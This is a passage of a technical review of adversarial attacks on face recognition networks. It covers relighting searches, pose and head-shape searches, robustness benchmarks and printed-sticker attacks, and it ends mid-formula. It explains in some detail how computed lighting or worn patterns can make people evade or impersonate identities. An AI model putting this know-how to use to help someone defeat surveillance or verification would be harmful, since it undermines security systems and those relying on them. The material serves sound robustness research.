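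Eigenface systems use a single subspace for everybody, so a perturbation perpendicular to it has no effect. *Hill-Climbing Attack to an Eigenface-Based Face Verification System* describes an attack on such a system in which the attacker submits artificial candidates, reads the similarity scores that the system returns, and generates new candidates resembling the best ones until a score passes the threshold. The attack got past the system for over 85% of the accounts it targeted, and all of its progress came from changes within the subspace. *On the vulnerability of face verification systems to hill-climbing attacks* reports a similar success rate against a system that compares parts of the face. The attacker needed the returned scores and could submit candidates that looked nothing like an ordinary photograph, so the result is weak evidence about attacks under a pixel limit.

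## Computer searches for lighting and poses that cause errors

Immunity to off-subspace perturbations does not protect a classifier against changes of light. To find out how deep networks cope with light and pose, researchers have searched for the worst cases by computer. They hold the person fixed, describe the light or the head pose by a few numbers, render the face for a trial setting of those numbers, and adjust the setting until the network makes an error. Write θ for the numbers, R(θ) for the resulting picture and r for a reference picture of the same person. A search for dodging solves

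minimise over θ: s(R(θ), r), with θ inside a permitted range.

### Nine numbers instead of twelve thousand

PGD on an aligned grey crop adjusts 12,544 pixel values independently, while a search over light may adjust only nine spherical-harmonic coefficients, which determine every pixel. If the score's gradient were constant and pointed in a random direction, relighting would have to change the picture √(12,544/9), or about 37, times as much as a pixel attack to lower the score equally. To match a perturbation of 8/255 per pixel, it would have to change the picture by more than the difference between a completely black picture and a completely white one. Relighting can therefore match such a pixel attack only if the network is unusually sensitive to light.

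On the other hand, a change of light can be very large and still look natural. Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, proposed limiting the change in physical quantities, such as the light, instead of the change in pixels. In one of their examples the largest pixel change is about 0.82 of the brightness range, 26 times the usual 8/255. They built a renderer that calculates how each pixel responds to each lighting coefficient, and combined this with the network's gradient through the chain rule:

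∂s/∂θ = (∂s/∂x) · (∂x/∂θ).

The first factor is the pixel gradient that PGD uses, and the second converts it into a direction for the lamp.

Liu and colleagues tested everyday objects, not faces, and described the light with 49 coefficients for each of three colours. Under the light they found, a network labelled a T-shirt as a miniskirt. A light computed for one camera position also fooled the network from 29.4% of new positions, and a light computed for five positions did so from 64.2%. Errors were harder to find when they restricted the light to a three-parameter model of daylight.

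With so few parameters, a search can also work without access to the network's internals. It can raise and lower each number slightly and compare the network's scores, which takes 18 images per step for nine numbers, compared with 25,088 for the pixels of a face crop. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) used this method to rotate and move 3D models of 30 objects, mostly vehicles. The method produced a chosen wrong label in 92% of trials, compared with 78% for random search. Gradients from an approximate differentiable renderer succeeded in only 32% because they were too noisy.

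The network recognised the typical object in only 3.09% of random poses, but the random poses included distant and upside-down vehicles. Small changes to poses that the network had recognised are more informative. The smallest rotation that caused an error was typically 10.3 degrees sideways (yaw), 8.0 degrees up or down (pitch) and 9.2 degrees in the picture plane (roll). These angles don't apply directly to faces, where alignment corrects roll.

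### Adversarial relighting

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Relighting Against Face Recognition*, applied the search over light to photographs of faces. They use the Lambertian model, in which each pixel of the photograph I is the product of albedo and shading:

I = ρ · f(N, L).

Here N stands for the surface normals, L for the nine coefficients of the light, and f for the shading they produce. The same face under a new light L′ has brightness ρ · f(N, L′). Dividing one equation by the other gives

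I′ = I · f(N, L′) / f(N, L).

The albedo cancels, so the method needs only the normals and the original light, which Zhang and colleagues estimate from the photograph. They call the method albedo-quotient relighting. It builds on the "quotient image" that Shashua and Riklin-Raviv used in 2001 to re-render faces from a few reference pictures.

For example, if a patch of cheek has a brightness of 0.40 and the estimated shading is 0.8, a new light with a shading of 0.2 reduces the brightness to 0.10. The formula treats everything else in the photograph as skin colour, including cast shadows. If the nose casts a shadow on a patch that faces the lamp, the patch may have a brightness of only 0.10 although its calculated shading is 0.8. The method then treats the patch as dark skin and keeps it dark even when the new lamp would reach it. The relit picture can therefore contain shadows from two different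 lamps.

The attack minimises the similarity between the relit picture and the original without changing any coefficient by more than ε. It takes ten steps of size ε/10, using the sign of the gradient as PGD does. The search has to start slightly away from the original, as in a pixel attack that compares a picture with itself.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a network to produce the harmful light in one pass. One module estimates the light in a photograph, a second changes it, and a third renders the face under the new light. They trained the first and third modules on ordinary relighting, then froze them and trained the second to lower the similarity score while keeping the average pixel change small. In one version, the second module's weights also depend on the face, so two people in the same light can receive different attacks.

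Zhang and colleagues ran their tests on CelebA and VGGFace2, two large collections of photographs, using 16 pictures of each person. They relit eight and compared these with the other eight and with pictures of other people. They used FaceNet to guide the attack, then tested the same relit pictures on ArcFace and CosFace, two later networks. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random pair of pictures of one person scores higher than a random pair of pictures of different people. Perfect separation gives 1, and guessing gives 0.5. BRISQUE and NIQE estimate how unnatural a picture looks from its statistics alone, and higher values mean it looks less natural. The results for CelebA follow.

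| Light | AUC, FaceNet | AUC, ArcFace | AUC, CosFace | BRISQUE | NIQE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.997 | 0.946 | 0.961 | 33.5 | 4.23 |
| Random, ε = 0.4 | 0.993 | 0.926 | 0.942 | 34.2 | 4.35 |
| Search, ε = 0.4 | 0.895 | 0.839 | 0.849 | 39.9 | 4.83 |
| Random, ε = 0.8 | 0.951 | 0.877 | 0.884 | 38.1 | 4.92 |
| Search, ε = 0.8 | 0.725 | 0.730 | 0.733 | 44.7 | 5.70 |
| Learned, adapted to the face | 0.963 | 0.853 | 0.867 | 36.9 | 4.35 |

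With the strongest search, a pair of images of different people scored higher than a pair of images of the same person about 28% of the time, up from 0.35% in the original light. Part of this increase comes from the size of the change in light. At the same ε in the table, random light usually changes the original less than the search can, because its coefficients are spread evenly between −ε and ε, with a typical change of 0.58ε, while the search can push every coefficient to the limit. A fairer comparison is between the search at ε = 0.4 and random light at ε = 0.8, which has a typical change of 0.46. The search still lowered the AUC more, to 0.895 compared with 0.951 for random light, so the choice of light matters as well as the amount of change.

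The attack transferred well to ArcFace and CosFace. The learned version lowered their AUC by about 0.09, compared with 0.03 for FaceNet, the network that guided its training. Random light at ε = 0.4 also lowered their AUC more than FaceNet's, by about 0.02 compared with 0.004. ArcFace and CosFace probably already had smaller margins on these photographs, so these results don't show that all three networks share one specific weakness.

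Zhang and colleagues report no success rate at a fixed threshold, and an AUC can't replace one because it averages over all thresholds. At the strict threshold of a deployed system, the share of people who would escape recognition could be much higher or lower than the AUC suggests.

To see which light was most harmful, the researchers recorded the points on a sphere around the face where the light had changed most. With small changes, these points clustered in four places around the centre. Light from below became especially harmful with larger changes. The direct search tended to produce light from one main direction, while the learned version produced patterns too complex to come from a single lamp.

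*RenderBender* (2024), a survey of attacks that use differentiable rendering, still described attacks on scene lighting as underexplored. Later work has extended relighting to other systems that process faces. In *Lighting is Unreliable*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) relit videos to disrupt programs that measure heart rate from the face. *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026) combines relighting with small pixel changes to protect photographs from face swapping. It again uses nine coefficients but holds the first two, which control overall brightness, fixed to avoid poorly lit pictures. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey of privacy methods, lists adversarial relighting as a way to avoid recognition without conspicuous projected patterns.

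### Searching for difficult heads and poses

Relighting starts from a photograph in one pose, so it can't show the far side of the head. In *Simulated Adversarial Testing of Face Recognition Models*, Ruiz, Kortylewski and colleagues instead used FLAME, a 3D model of the human head built from 3,800 scans. Its parameters control the shape of the head, and a separate model supplies the skin. They rendered two pictures of each simulated person and tested whether a recogniser matched them.

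This search can change the person, but it always does so in both pictures, so they still show the same person. It therefore looks for people who are hard for the network to recognise across poses, and nobody has to judge whether a change has altered someone's identity. The simulator can also vary the light, but Ruiz and colleagues didn't include light in the search.

The search treats the recogniser as a black box. It draws trial settings from a bell curve, scores them, and moves the centre of the curve towards settings that gave low similarity. In the first experiment, one picture was frontal and the other a profile, and the search could change 15 shape and 15 skin parameters. The network verified 99 of 100 random people, but it failed on 64 of the final faces from 100 searches of up to 200 steps each.

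The second experiment used 30 shape parameters, 30 skin parameters and two pose parameters. Yaw could reach a full profile on either side, and pitch could reach 22.5 degrees up or down. All four networks were about 99% accurate on a standard set of real photographs. The first results column in the table gives the percentage of random faces that the network verified, and the other columns give the percentage of searches that ended without an error. "Random optimisation" is a simpler search that tries random changes.

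| Network and training loss | Random faces | Random optimisation | Learned search |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ArcFace | 99.9 | 93 | 49 |
| ResNet50, CosFace | 99.9 | 86 | 57 |
| SE-ResNet50, ArcFace | 99.8 | 73 | 34 |
| MobileNet, ArcFace | 100 | 96 | 58 |

The 49% for the first network is the share of learned-search runs that found no error, not the share of faces the network judges correctly. The learned search found 51 errors in 12,587 steps, a rate of about 0.4%, while random sampling found one in 1,000. If random sampling also had 200 attempts per run, a rate of one in 1,000 would produce an error in about 18% of runs. The learned search succeeded in 51%, so its advantage is smaller than it appears from the gap between 99.9% and 49%. The estimate for random sampling is very uncertain because it rests on one error.

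The effect of pose is clearest in the random faces. With the first network, their average similarity was 0.518 when the second picture was always a profile and 0.766 when its yaw was random. These averages were 0.22 and 0.47 above the threshold of 0.298. The two experiments also used different numbers of shape and skin parameters, but the turn to full profile probably explains most of the difference.

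Many of the faces that caused errors had features that are hard to compare between frontal and profile views, such as a long nose or a tucked jaw. Ruiz and colleagues show in the supplementary material that one shape parameter pulls in the jaw, which changes the profile strongly but the frontal view very little. Very pale or dark skin and facial asymmetry also recurred.

They then tested whether the errors were isolated. Starting from one failure, they checked its neighbours on a grid of shape and skin values, then the neighbours of every new failure, until the region stopped growing. When they varied two parameters, they found a connected region of errors for the ResNet50 trained with the ArcFace loss. The other networks had no such region in this small test.

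Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues, in *Towards Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*, searched StyleGAN, a network that generates realistic faces from a list of 512 numbers called a latent code. Earlier work had found directions in this space that mostly change one attribute of the face. Pérez and colleagues used five of them, for pose, age, gender, smile and eyeglasses. If w is the code of a face and vᵢ is the direction for attribute i, the altered code is

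w′ = w + Σ δᵢvᵢ, with Σ (δᵢ/εᵢ)² ≤ 1.

The limits εᵢ were 0.5 for pose, age and eyeglasses, 0.2 for gender and 0.8 for smile. All the attributes share one budget, so a search that uses the full 0.5 for pose can't change any other attribute.

The attacks targeted 5,000 generated faces in a gallery of 100,000. An attack succeeded if the altered face matched somebody else better than the original person. This happened for 15.1% of faces with ArcFace, 23.1% with a FaceNet trained on CASIA-WebFace, and 29.0% with a FaceNet trained on VGGFace2. Accuracy under attack fell from around 85% with 5,000 people in the gallery to around 70% with a million. The test had no match threshold and included nobody from outside the gallery, so it doesn't measure the risk in a watchlist search.

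Pérez and colleagues compared the attributes by calculating how much of the budget each successful attack used on each one. Eyeglasses ranked first for all three networks. Pose ranked second for ArcFace and third, behind age, for both FaceNets, where its lead over gender was not statistically significant. Smile and gender mattered least.

This ranking depends partly on the limits set for each change. A change of 0.5 can make glasses appear or disappear, but the same change in the pose direction turns the head only modestly. Pose might rank higher with a wider limit. The result is therefore evidence about small turns combined with other changes, and only weak evidence about full-profile views.

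Later generative attacks give the search much more freedom. *DiffAttack* (2026) trains small add-on modules for Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to steer a face towards an adversarial identity. *3D FaceShell* (2026) adds noise to the numerical representation of 3D face avatars to attack a model that processes images and text together. Unlike the five-direction search, which isolates pose, neither attack isolates light or pose, so their results are harder to connect to a particular condition in front of a camera. A method by Shahreza and colleagues, which *RenderBender* summarises, is a closer successor to the five-direction search. It reconstructs a 3D face from a stored recognition template and searches over camera rotations for a view that can impersonate the target.

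### A failed search is weak evidence of safety

Ruiz and colleagues' second experiment allowed every face and profile view that the first one allowed, and many more, so any error in the first search space also exists in the second. Yet the learned search found 64 errors in 100 runs in the smaller space and only 51 in the larger one. The extra parameters made errors harder to find. Ruiz and colleagues report that the search often became stuck at the edge of the permitted range.

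In an even stronger example from Pérez and colleagues, PGD found errors within the budget for about 755 of the 5,000 faces with ArcFace. A second method, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error, found an error for every face, but only three were within the budget. Someone who ran only the second method might have concluded that ArcFace was almost perfectly robust.

Pérez and colleagues also tried to prove robustness with randomised smoothing, but few faces received a certificate that covered the whole permitted region. They conclude that stronger attacks could fool the networks. This doesn't follow, because a missing certificate doesn't show whether such an attack exists. The certificates also concern the vote over altered faces, not the original network's answer.

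### From rendered faces to real cameras

An optimiser can exploit errors in the renderer as well as weaknesses in the recogniser. If the renderer draws an unrealistic shadow that happens to lower the score, the search will move towards it. The predicted drop will therefore tend to be larger than the drop in front of a real camera, even if the renderer is accurate on average.

In a physical test, Zhang and colleagues photographed one volunteer with a fixed camera, computed lighting intended to cause recognition errors, and reproduced it with a bulb on a robotic arm. Each time the arm moved, they estimated the current light from a new picture and drew it on an imaginary sphere. The brightest point on the sphere showed the bulb's direction, and the size of the bright area showed its distance. They moved the arm until this pattern matched the computed one.

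The volunteer's similarity to a reference picture was 0.710 in the original light, 0.311 in the digitally relit picture and 0.590 in the real photograph under the bulb. The physical light produced only about 30% of the predicted drop, although the relit picture and the photograph looked alike. Random relighting had only a slight effect. The test shows that a computed light can lower the similarity score of a real photograph, but one volunteer is too few to establish how often it works. The report of the test gives no threshold, so it is unclear whether the system would have rejected the volunteer.

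Some computed lights may be impossible to reproduce with any lamps. The shading of a patch with normal u is a + b · u plus finer terms, where a is a constant and b is a vector. For a single distant lamp, the length of b is exactly 2a. With several lamps, the constants add up, while the vectors partly cancel unless the lamps share a direction, so every real light satisfies ‖b‖ ≤ 2a. A search that starts from a lamp with a = 0.25 and ‖b‖ = 0.50 and can change each by 0.10 could reach a = 0.15 and ‖b‖ = 0.60. Because ‖b‖ then exceeds 2a, this would require negative light from some directions. The optimisation by Zhang and colleagues limits only the distance from the original light and doesn't exclude such cases.

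A single bulb also can't reproduce some lighting, including the complex patterns from their learned attack. Liu and colleagues photographed 500 views of real oranges under a projector, but they used the photos to test training on relit images, not to recreate the lights that had fooled their network.

Ruiz and colleagues tested whether simulated faces reveal a network's real weaknesses by deliberately creating weaknesses to certain poses. They trained one network without photographs of faces turned far to one side, a second without faces turned far to the other side, and a third on all the photographs. They then compared a frontal view with turned views of 25 simulated people. At full profile on the side missing from each network's training data, the first scored 0.18 below the third, and the second scored 0.16 below it. On frontal views, all three scored within 0.01 of each other.

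The simulator can therefore reveal a real gap in the training data. The match was imperfect, because the first network also scored 0.10 lower on the side for which it had seen all the photographs. The test also showed only that a known weakness appears in simulation, whereas a tester who finds an error in simulation wants to know whether it exists in reality. Ruiz and colleagues write in the *Supplementary Material* that this is the hardest part of the method. Although a head turn has a clear counterpart in a photograph, a combination of 60 shape and skin values may have no close match among real people.

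Alcorn and colleagues checked their renders more directly. They kept the 30 best of about 100 3D models, and in ordinary poses the network recognised 83.2% of the renders, compared with 77.5% of real test photographs. They also found real photographs that the network misclassified and reproduced the poses with their models. These checks make gross rendering errors an unlikely explanation for failures in similar poses, but they can't confirm that the renders were accurate in each unusual pose the search found.

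None of these checks establishes whether the altered face still shows the same person. In the simulator, the identity is known because both pictures use the same head. Relighting keeps the estimated shape and skin fixed, but a face in extreme light may become unrecognisable to people too. Zhang and colleagues measured only how natural the pictures looked, and their measure was rough. Unaltered VGGFace2 photographs scored 41.7 on BRISQUE, worse than the 39.9 of CelebA faces after the search at ε = 0.4.

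Whether an altered face still shows the same person is most uncertain with StyleGAN, because the search can change apparent age and gender. Pérez and colleagues set the limits on these changes by looking at many generated faces and choosing values at which the results "arguably" showed the original person. They also warn that the directions are not fully separate, so a change meant for one attribute can alter others. The choice of limits strongly affects the result: ArcFace's accuracy was 98.3% with limits a quarter as large and 4.1% with limits eight times as large, where many of the altered faces may no longer show the same person. Independent judges who compared the original and altered faces could help separate the network's errors from real changes of identity.

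## Benchmarks on face photographs

Searches over generated faces leave some doubt about whether an altered face still shows the same person. Benchmarks reduce this doubt by starting from labelled photographs of real people and changing them all by a fixed procedure. Many use Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a collection of 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people. Its standard test has 6,000 pairs of photographs, half of which show the same person, so random guessing gives about 50% accuracy. Some benchmarks simulate changes that happen without an attacker, such as poor light, and others add perturbations computed to cause errors.

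### Simulated light and pose

*OODFace* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied 30 kinds of change, each at five strengths, to LFW and two other collections. It tested 19 published networks and three commercial services. The table covers the changes most closely related to light and pose. Losses are in percentage points, averaged over the five strengths and all 19 networks. On the unaltered LFW pairs, these networks scored an average of 99.4%.

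| Change | How the pictures were altered | Average loss | Accuracy of worst and best network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Overall brightness changed | 0.7 | 95.7 and 99.7 |
| Contrast | Differences between light and dark reduced | 10.2 | 83.8 and 99.1 |
| Saturation | Colours weakened or exaggerated | 0.6 | 96.8 and 99.7 |
| Colour shift | All hues moved by the same amount | 0.2 | 97.1 and 99.8 |
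| Shot noise | Random grain added, as from a camera in dim light | 18 | 70.2 and 93.0 |
| Head rotation | Head turned by an image generator | 3.2 | 94.8 and 96.8 |

The averages do not show how sharply accuracy can fall at low contrast. The mildest setting shrinks each pixel's distance from the average brightness to 0.4 of its original value, and the strongest to 0.05. FaceNet still scored 96.9% at a factor of 0.2, but only 78.7% at 0.1 and 50.3%, no better than guessing, at 0.05. AdaFace, another network, scored 98.4% at 0.05, so the pictures still contained enough information to recognise people. Five other networks with AdaFace's architecture scored only 55% to 60% at that setting. Kang and colleagues credit AdaFace's training loss, which weights pictures by their quality, but differences in training data may also have helped.

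Apart from the random grain, each of these changes applies the same rule to every pixel, whereas a lamp at the side brightens one cheek and leaves the other in shadow. The small loss for brightness is therefore weak evidence of robustness to side light, under which most of the image operators that Adini, Moses and Ullman tested failed.

For the rotation test, Kang and colleagues used a method that finds a generator code reproducing the photograph and then moves the code in the direction that changes pose. Turning the head to the left lowered the score by 3.1 points at the mildest level and 3.5 at the strongest, which they describe as a full side view, so almost all of the loss appeared after a slight turn. Mild edits to age, mouth and eyes lowered the score by about as much. AdaFace scored between 96.79% and 96.86% on all eight of these mild edits, and two of the commercial services scored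 about 96.7% on both rotations. One explanation is that the generator spoiled the same 3% or so of the pairs whichever feature was edited. In that case, the turn itself lowered the score by well under one point.

Kang and colleagues also tested the networks on Celebrities in Frontal-Profile (CFP), which pairs frontal photographs with real side views. On unaltered photographs, average accuracy was 92.1%, 7.3 points lower than on LFW, and SphereFace's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 79.8%. Pose may not account for the whole difference, because the two collections show different people, but the generated rotations probably understate the effect of really turning the head.

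The brightness change caused a drop of 1.6 points on CFP, compared with 0.7 on LFW. This difference is consistent with a turned head already reducing the score margin.

The commercial services often failed before they could compare two faces. At reduced contrast, Aliyun's service rejected 35% of the samples and Tencent's rejected 4.6%, usually because they detected no face. Both were more than 99% accurate on the samples they accepted. Shot noise raised the rejection rates to 94% for Aliyun and 63% for Tencent. Kang and colleagues detected and aligned the faces for the 19 networks before degrading the images, so the networks' scores don't include detection failures. An undetected face is an inconvenience when unlocking a phone, but it lets a person pass a watchlist camera without being checked against the list.

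### Attacks on fifteen networks

In *RobFR*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020) measured the smallest perturbation that causes an error. They attacked 15 undefended networks, nine defended ones and two commercial services. Their main white-box attack was the basic iterative method, which is essentially PGD started from the unaltered picture. For each pair of photographs, they ran the attack for 20 steps and searched for the smallest limit ε on the change to each pixel at which it succeeded. The table gives the median ε for ten of the networks, in units of 1/255 of the brightness range.

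| Architecture | Training loss | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | LMCL | 1.17 | 0.91 |
| ShuffleNetV1 | LMCL | 1.28 | 0.77 |
| MobileFaceNet | LMCL | 1.44 | 0.94 |
| ResNet50 | LMCL | 1.59 | 1.05 |
| IResNet50 | LMCL | 1.78 | 1.09 |
| IResNet50 | ArcFace | 1.72 | 1.25 |
| IResNet50 | Softmax | 1.66 | 1.41 |
| IResNet50 | A-Softmax | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| IResNet50 | AM-Softmax | 1.41 | 0.92 |
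| InceptionResNet (FaceNet) | Triplet | 1.17 | 1.31 |

Every median is below 2/255, a quarter of the usual limit of 8/255, so the differences between undefended networks are small compared with the strength of an ordinary digital attack.

Yang and colleagues conclude that architecture matters more than the training loss, and that larger networks resist attacks better. Their dodging results support the claim about architecture. The median ranges from 1.17 to 1.78 across architectures when the loss is fixed at LMCL (the loss used to train CosFace), and from 1.41 to 1.78 across losses when the architecture is fixed at IResNet50. For impersonation, however, the loss makes the larger difference, with the median ranging from 0.92 to 1.41 across losses and from 0.77 to 1.09 across architectures. Larger networks were also not always more resistant, since MobileFaceNet, with 1.2 million parameters,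 resisted both attacks better than MobileNetV2, with 2.9 million.

It is also doubtful that the choice of loss explains the differences in results. LMCL and AM-Softmax use the same formula with different constants, yet the networks trained with them had the highest and lowest dodging results of the five IResNet50 networks. Settings and chance differences between training runs may matter as much as the choice of loss, and one trained network per combination is not enough to separate these causes.

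For 14 of the 15 undefended networks, impersonation needed a smaller perturbation than dodging. Yang and colleagues nevertheless describe impersonation as the harder attack in general. The comparison depends on the threshold, which they set to maximise accuracy on LFW. At a bank's stricter threshold, dodging could need the smaller perturbation.

The black-box attacks used a higher pixel limit of 8/255, took 100 steps, and used each of the 15 networks in turn as a substitute to craft perturbations against the others. Perturbations transferred best between networks with similar architectures or similar losses, and small networks such as MobileNet and ShuffleNet were easy targets. Transfer was weakest with FaceNet, which differs from the others in both architecture and loss.

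Yang and colleagues also improved transfer. Different face networks rely on different parts of the face, so a perturbation can come to depend on the region the substitute network uses. At each step, their attack hides four small squares around randomly chosen landmarks, such as the eyes and nose, before calculating the gradient. This makes the perturbation rely on several parts of the face, and it fooled unknown networks more often than the standard attacks did.

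Tong and colleagues' *FaceSec*, published a year later, also used simulated stickers. Yang and colleagues object that a sticker's success depends on its position, shape and size, which makes it hard to compare networks fairly over thousands of faces. A limit on how much each pixel can change is easier to apply uniformly, although it assumes an attacker who can edit the image file.

### Attacks prepared in advance

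Searching for a new perturbation for every picture and every network takes time and usually requires access to the network. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems*, propose doing the search once and reusing the results. Their test suite, RobFace, is a fixed collection of altered pictures, grouped into pixel perturbations, facial accessories and natural changes such as lens distortion. A tester runs a recogniser on the pictures and counts the errors. They report that this is more than 200 times faster than existing methods.

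A set of attacked pictures cannot rank networks if it fools all of them or none. Zhang and Sun therefore choose a combination of pictures whose results on a group of networks agree with those of slower attacks and mathematical estimates, and then check the agreement on other networks. Because a developer could train a network to pass a known test, Zhang and Sun also offer to vary the set of pictures using a secret random number.

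A fixed suite tests whether adversarial pictures made using other networks also fool a new one. The new network may resist these pictures because it differs from the networks used to make them, and still fail against a perturbation computed for it. A bad score is therefore stronger evidence that a network is vulnerable than a good score is that it is robust.

A competition at the 2025 International Joint Conference on Biometrics also used prepared attacks (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025, *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025*). Entrants trained recognisers using ten kinds of attack, and the recognisers were then evaluated in a private test. The organisers computed attacks on a publicly available ArcFace network that was not in the competition. The private test started from 11,000 pairs of pictures of the same person and 100,000 pairs of different people, and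 included 44,000 dodging attempts and 220,000 impersonation attempts. The report gives no limits on pixel changes, so its success rates are not comparable with those of RobFR.

The private test used four attacks. SI-FGSM calculates gradients over several scaled copies of a picture, and PI-FGSM applies its changes in patches. The other two don't use gradients. One draws a grid of black lines over the face, and the other alters the most significant bits of the pixel values, which leaves visible artefacts. Tremoço and colleagues call the test attacks unseen, although PI-FGSM is among the ten training attacks.

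The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against three entries. The last row gives the equal error rate on unattacked pictures, which is the error rate at the threshold where the false match and false non-match rates are equal.

| Attack | Team-Roma | Gradient Ascent | SaeidUCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodging, black grid | 71.1 | 73.2 | 53.8 |
| Dodging, altered bits | 81.8 | 99.95 | 95.0 |
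| Dodging, PI-FGSM | 40.6 | 27.6 | 41.2 |
| Dodging, SI-FGSM | 14.0 | 20.8 | 41.3 |
| Impersonation, PI-FGSM | 19.8 | 13.9 | 46.8 |
| Impersonation, SI-FGSM | 6.1 | 10.9 | 47.1 |
| No attack (equal error rate) | 4.1 | 12.9 | 39.2 |

The black grid and the altered bits harmed recognition the most, although neither requires any knowledge of the network. They are more like the occlusion and noise in OODFace than a computed perturbation. Averaging all the attacks into one robustness score therefore mixes tolerance of heavy image damage with resistance to small, deliberate changes.

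Some of the success rates are also close to the systems' ordinary error rates. SI-FGSM dodging succeeded against SaeidUCC's system 41.3% of the time, but that system had an equal error rate of 39.2% without an attack, so the perturbation may have added very few errors.

Team-Roma's winning system blurred each picture before passing it to a FaceNet network. Tremoço and colleagues credit the blur for the low success rates of SI-FGSM attacks on the system. However, the organisers computed the attacks on ArcFace, and Yang and colleagues had found that attacks transfer poorly between FaceNet and other networks. The results do not include the same FaceNet without the blur, so the choice of architecture could explain part of those low rates.

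In a separate part of the competition, entrants had to detect attacked pictures. The best detector overall missed 0.19% of them and wrongly flagged 3.47% of the clean ones. The clean pictures were of good quality, similar to visa photographs, so the test does not measure how many false alarms shadows or turned heads would cause.

### Do models that tolerate light and pose also resist attack?

The 15 undefended networks in RobFR also appear in OODFace, with the same names, architectures, losses and sizes, so their rankings can be compared. The following values, calculated from the published results, are rank correlations between each kind of accuracy in OODFace and the median pixel limit in RobFR. A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

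| Accuracy on | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered LFW pictures | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Changed brightness | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| Reduced contrast | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Generated head rotation | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Real frontal and profile pairs (CFP) | 0.64 | 0.78 |

Networks that tolerate changes in light and pose better tend to need larger perturbations to be fooled. But accuracy on unaltered pictures predicts resistance to dodging about as well as accuracy in changed light does. The simplest explanation is that some networks are better on all these tests, perhaps because they leave larger score margins. For impersonation, resistance is more closely related to accuracy under changed contrast and on real profile photographs than to ordinary accuracy. This difference could be due to chance, because there are only 15 networks and many share an architecture or a loss.

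FaceNet is a clear exception. It had the highest accuracy of the 15 networks on real frontal and profile pairs, but it tied with MobileNetV2 as the second easiest to dodge, after SphereFace.

The pattern reverses for networks trained on attacked pictures. In RobFR, the median limit for dodging was 10.3/255 for a network trained with PGD attacks, about six times as high as for the best undefended network. OODFace probably includes the same trained networks, since the training methods match and the ordinary accuracies in the two benchmarks differ by less than one point. In OODFace, reduced contrast lowered the PGD-trained network's accuracy from 90.9% on unaltered pictures to 61.6%, a loss of 29 points, compared with an average loss of 10 for the 19 undefended networks. All seven networks trained on attacked pictures scored between 58% and 66% at reduced contrast.

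A possible reason is that this training teaches a network to ignore small changes in brightness. The networks in RobFR trained on perturbations of up to 8 brightness levels out of 255. At the strongest contrast setting, a difference of 100 levels between an eyebrow and the skin shrinks to 5, within the range the network learned to ignore. Resisting small perturbations may therefore conflict directly with tolerating low-contrast pictures.

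### Combining light, pose and attack

These rankings come from separate tests of lighting and attacks, so they don't show whether poor light makes an attack easier. Testing that would require attacking pictures of the same people in good and poor light and, as with printed patterns, including unattacked pictures for comparison. The same design works for frontal and turned heads.

OODFace, RobFR and the 2025 competition do not include this comparison. Yang and colleagues repeated their attacks on the frontal and profile pairs of CFP and report similar overall conclusions about the networks. But CFP and LFW contain different people and different photographs, so comparing results on the two datasets cannot isolate the effect of pose on an attack.

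Kang and colleagues ran a small experiment with five face masks, made of materials ranging from printed paper to silicone. A second person wore each mask while a robotic arm recorded it from several angles. The researchers then applied simulated changes of light, pose and image quality to the recordings. These changes affected recognition of the masks differently from recognition of real faces. Five masks are too few to establish a general pattern, and the experiment changed the light only in the recorded images, not on the masks themselves.

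### Small test sets and different thresholds

On unaltered LFW pictures, the best networks are so close to perfect that their order depends on very few pairs. ElasticFace scored 99.80% and AdaFace 99.83%, or 12 and 10 errors in 6,000 pairs, and another set of photographs could easily reverse this order. The larger losses at low contrast are much less sensitive to chance, but they were measured on artificially altered pictures.

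LFW also cannot measure a false match rate of one in a million, because it has only 3,000 pairs of different people and a single false match is already a rate of one in 3,000. The thresholds in these benchmarks are therefore much looser than those of a strict deployment. At the equal-error threshold, Team-Roma's system would accept 4.1% of strangers, about 41,000 times the rate of one in a million.

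For the commercial services in OODFace, Kang and colleagues chose the best threshold separately for each dataset. A deployed system normally keeps the same threshold when the light changes, so it could make errors more often than the benchmark suggests.

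## Physical trials with worn objects and with light

The benchmarks alter image files, which an attacker standing in front of a camera usually can't reach. The attacker can instead wear a pattern or control the light, and the camera records the result along with every distortion introduced along the way. Wang and colleagues collected 40 papers on such physical attacks against face recognition, published between 2016 and 2024.

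### From the file to the face

A printer can't reproduce every colour on a screen, and the camera changes the colours again. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Face Recognition*, Zheng, Fan and colleagues (2021) measured the combined error for a printed sticker. After printing and photographing, its pixels typically differed from the file by about 12% of the brightness range, four times the usual digital limit of 8/255. They trained a small network to predict the colour change, which reduced the gap to about 8%. In a test with three people, stickers designed with this correction lowered the wearers' similarity to their own reference pictures by 0.03 to 0.07 more than stickers designed without it.

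The shape of the face also distorts the pattern. The apparent width of a flat patch is proportional to the cosine of its angle to the camera. If a patch faces the camera and the head turns by 30 degrees, the patch keeps 87% of its apparent width. A patch on a cheek that slants away by 45 degrees keeps only 37% of its initial apparent width after the same turn. A pattern that covers both areas is therefore squeezed unevenly, and alignment can't correct this.

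A digital perturbation adds a fixed amount to each pixel, but the effect of a worn pattern depends on the light. The printed pattern changes the albedo, which is multiplied by the incoming light to give brightness. Two printed colours with albedos of 0.6 and 0.4 differ in brightness by 0.2 in full light but by only 0.05 in a quarter of that light. A lamp at the side can leave one half of a pattern strong and the other half faint.

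### Averaging over light and pose

Attackers prepare for these distortions by simulating them. Zheng and colleagues write the picture that reaches the network as

x′ = B( (1 − M) · x + M · A(D(p)) ) + v.

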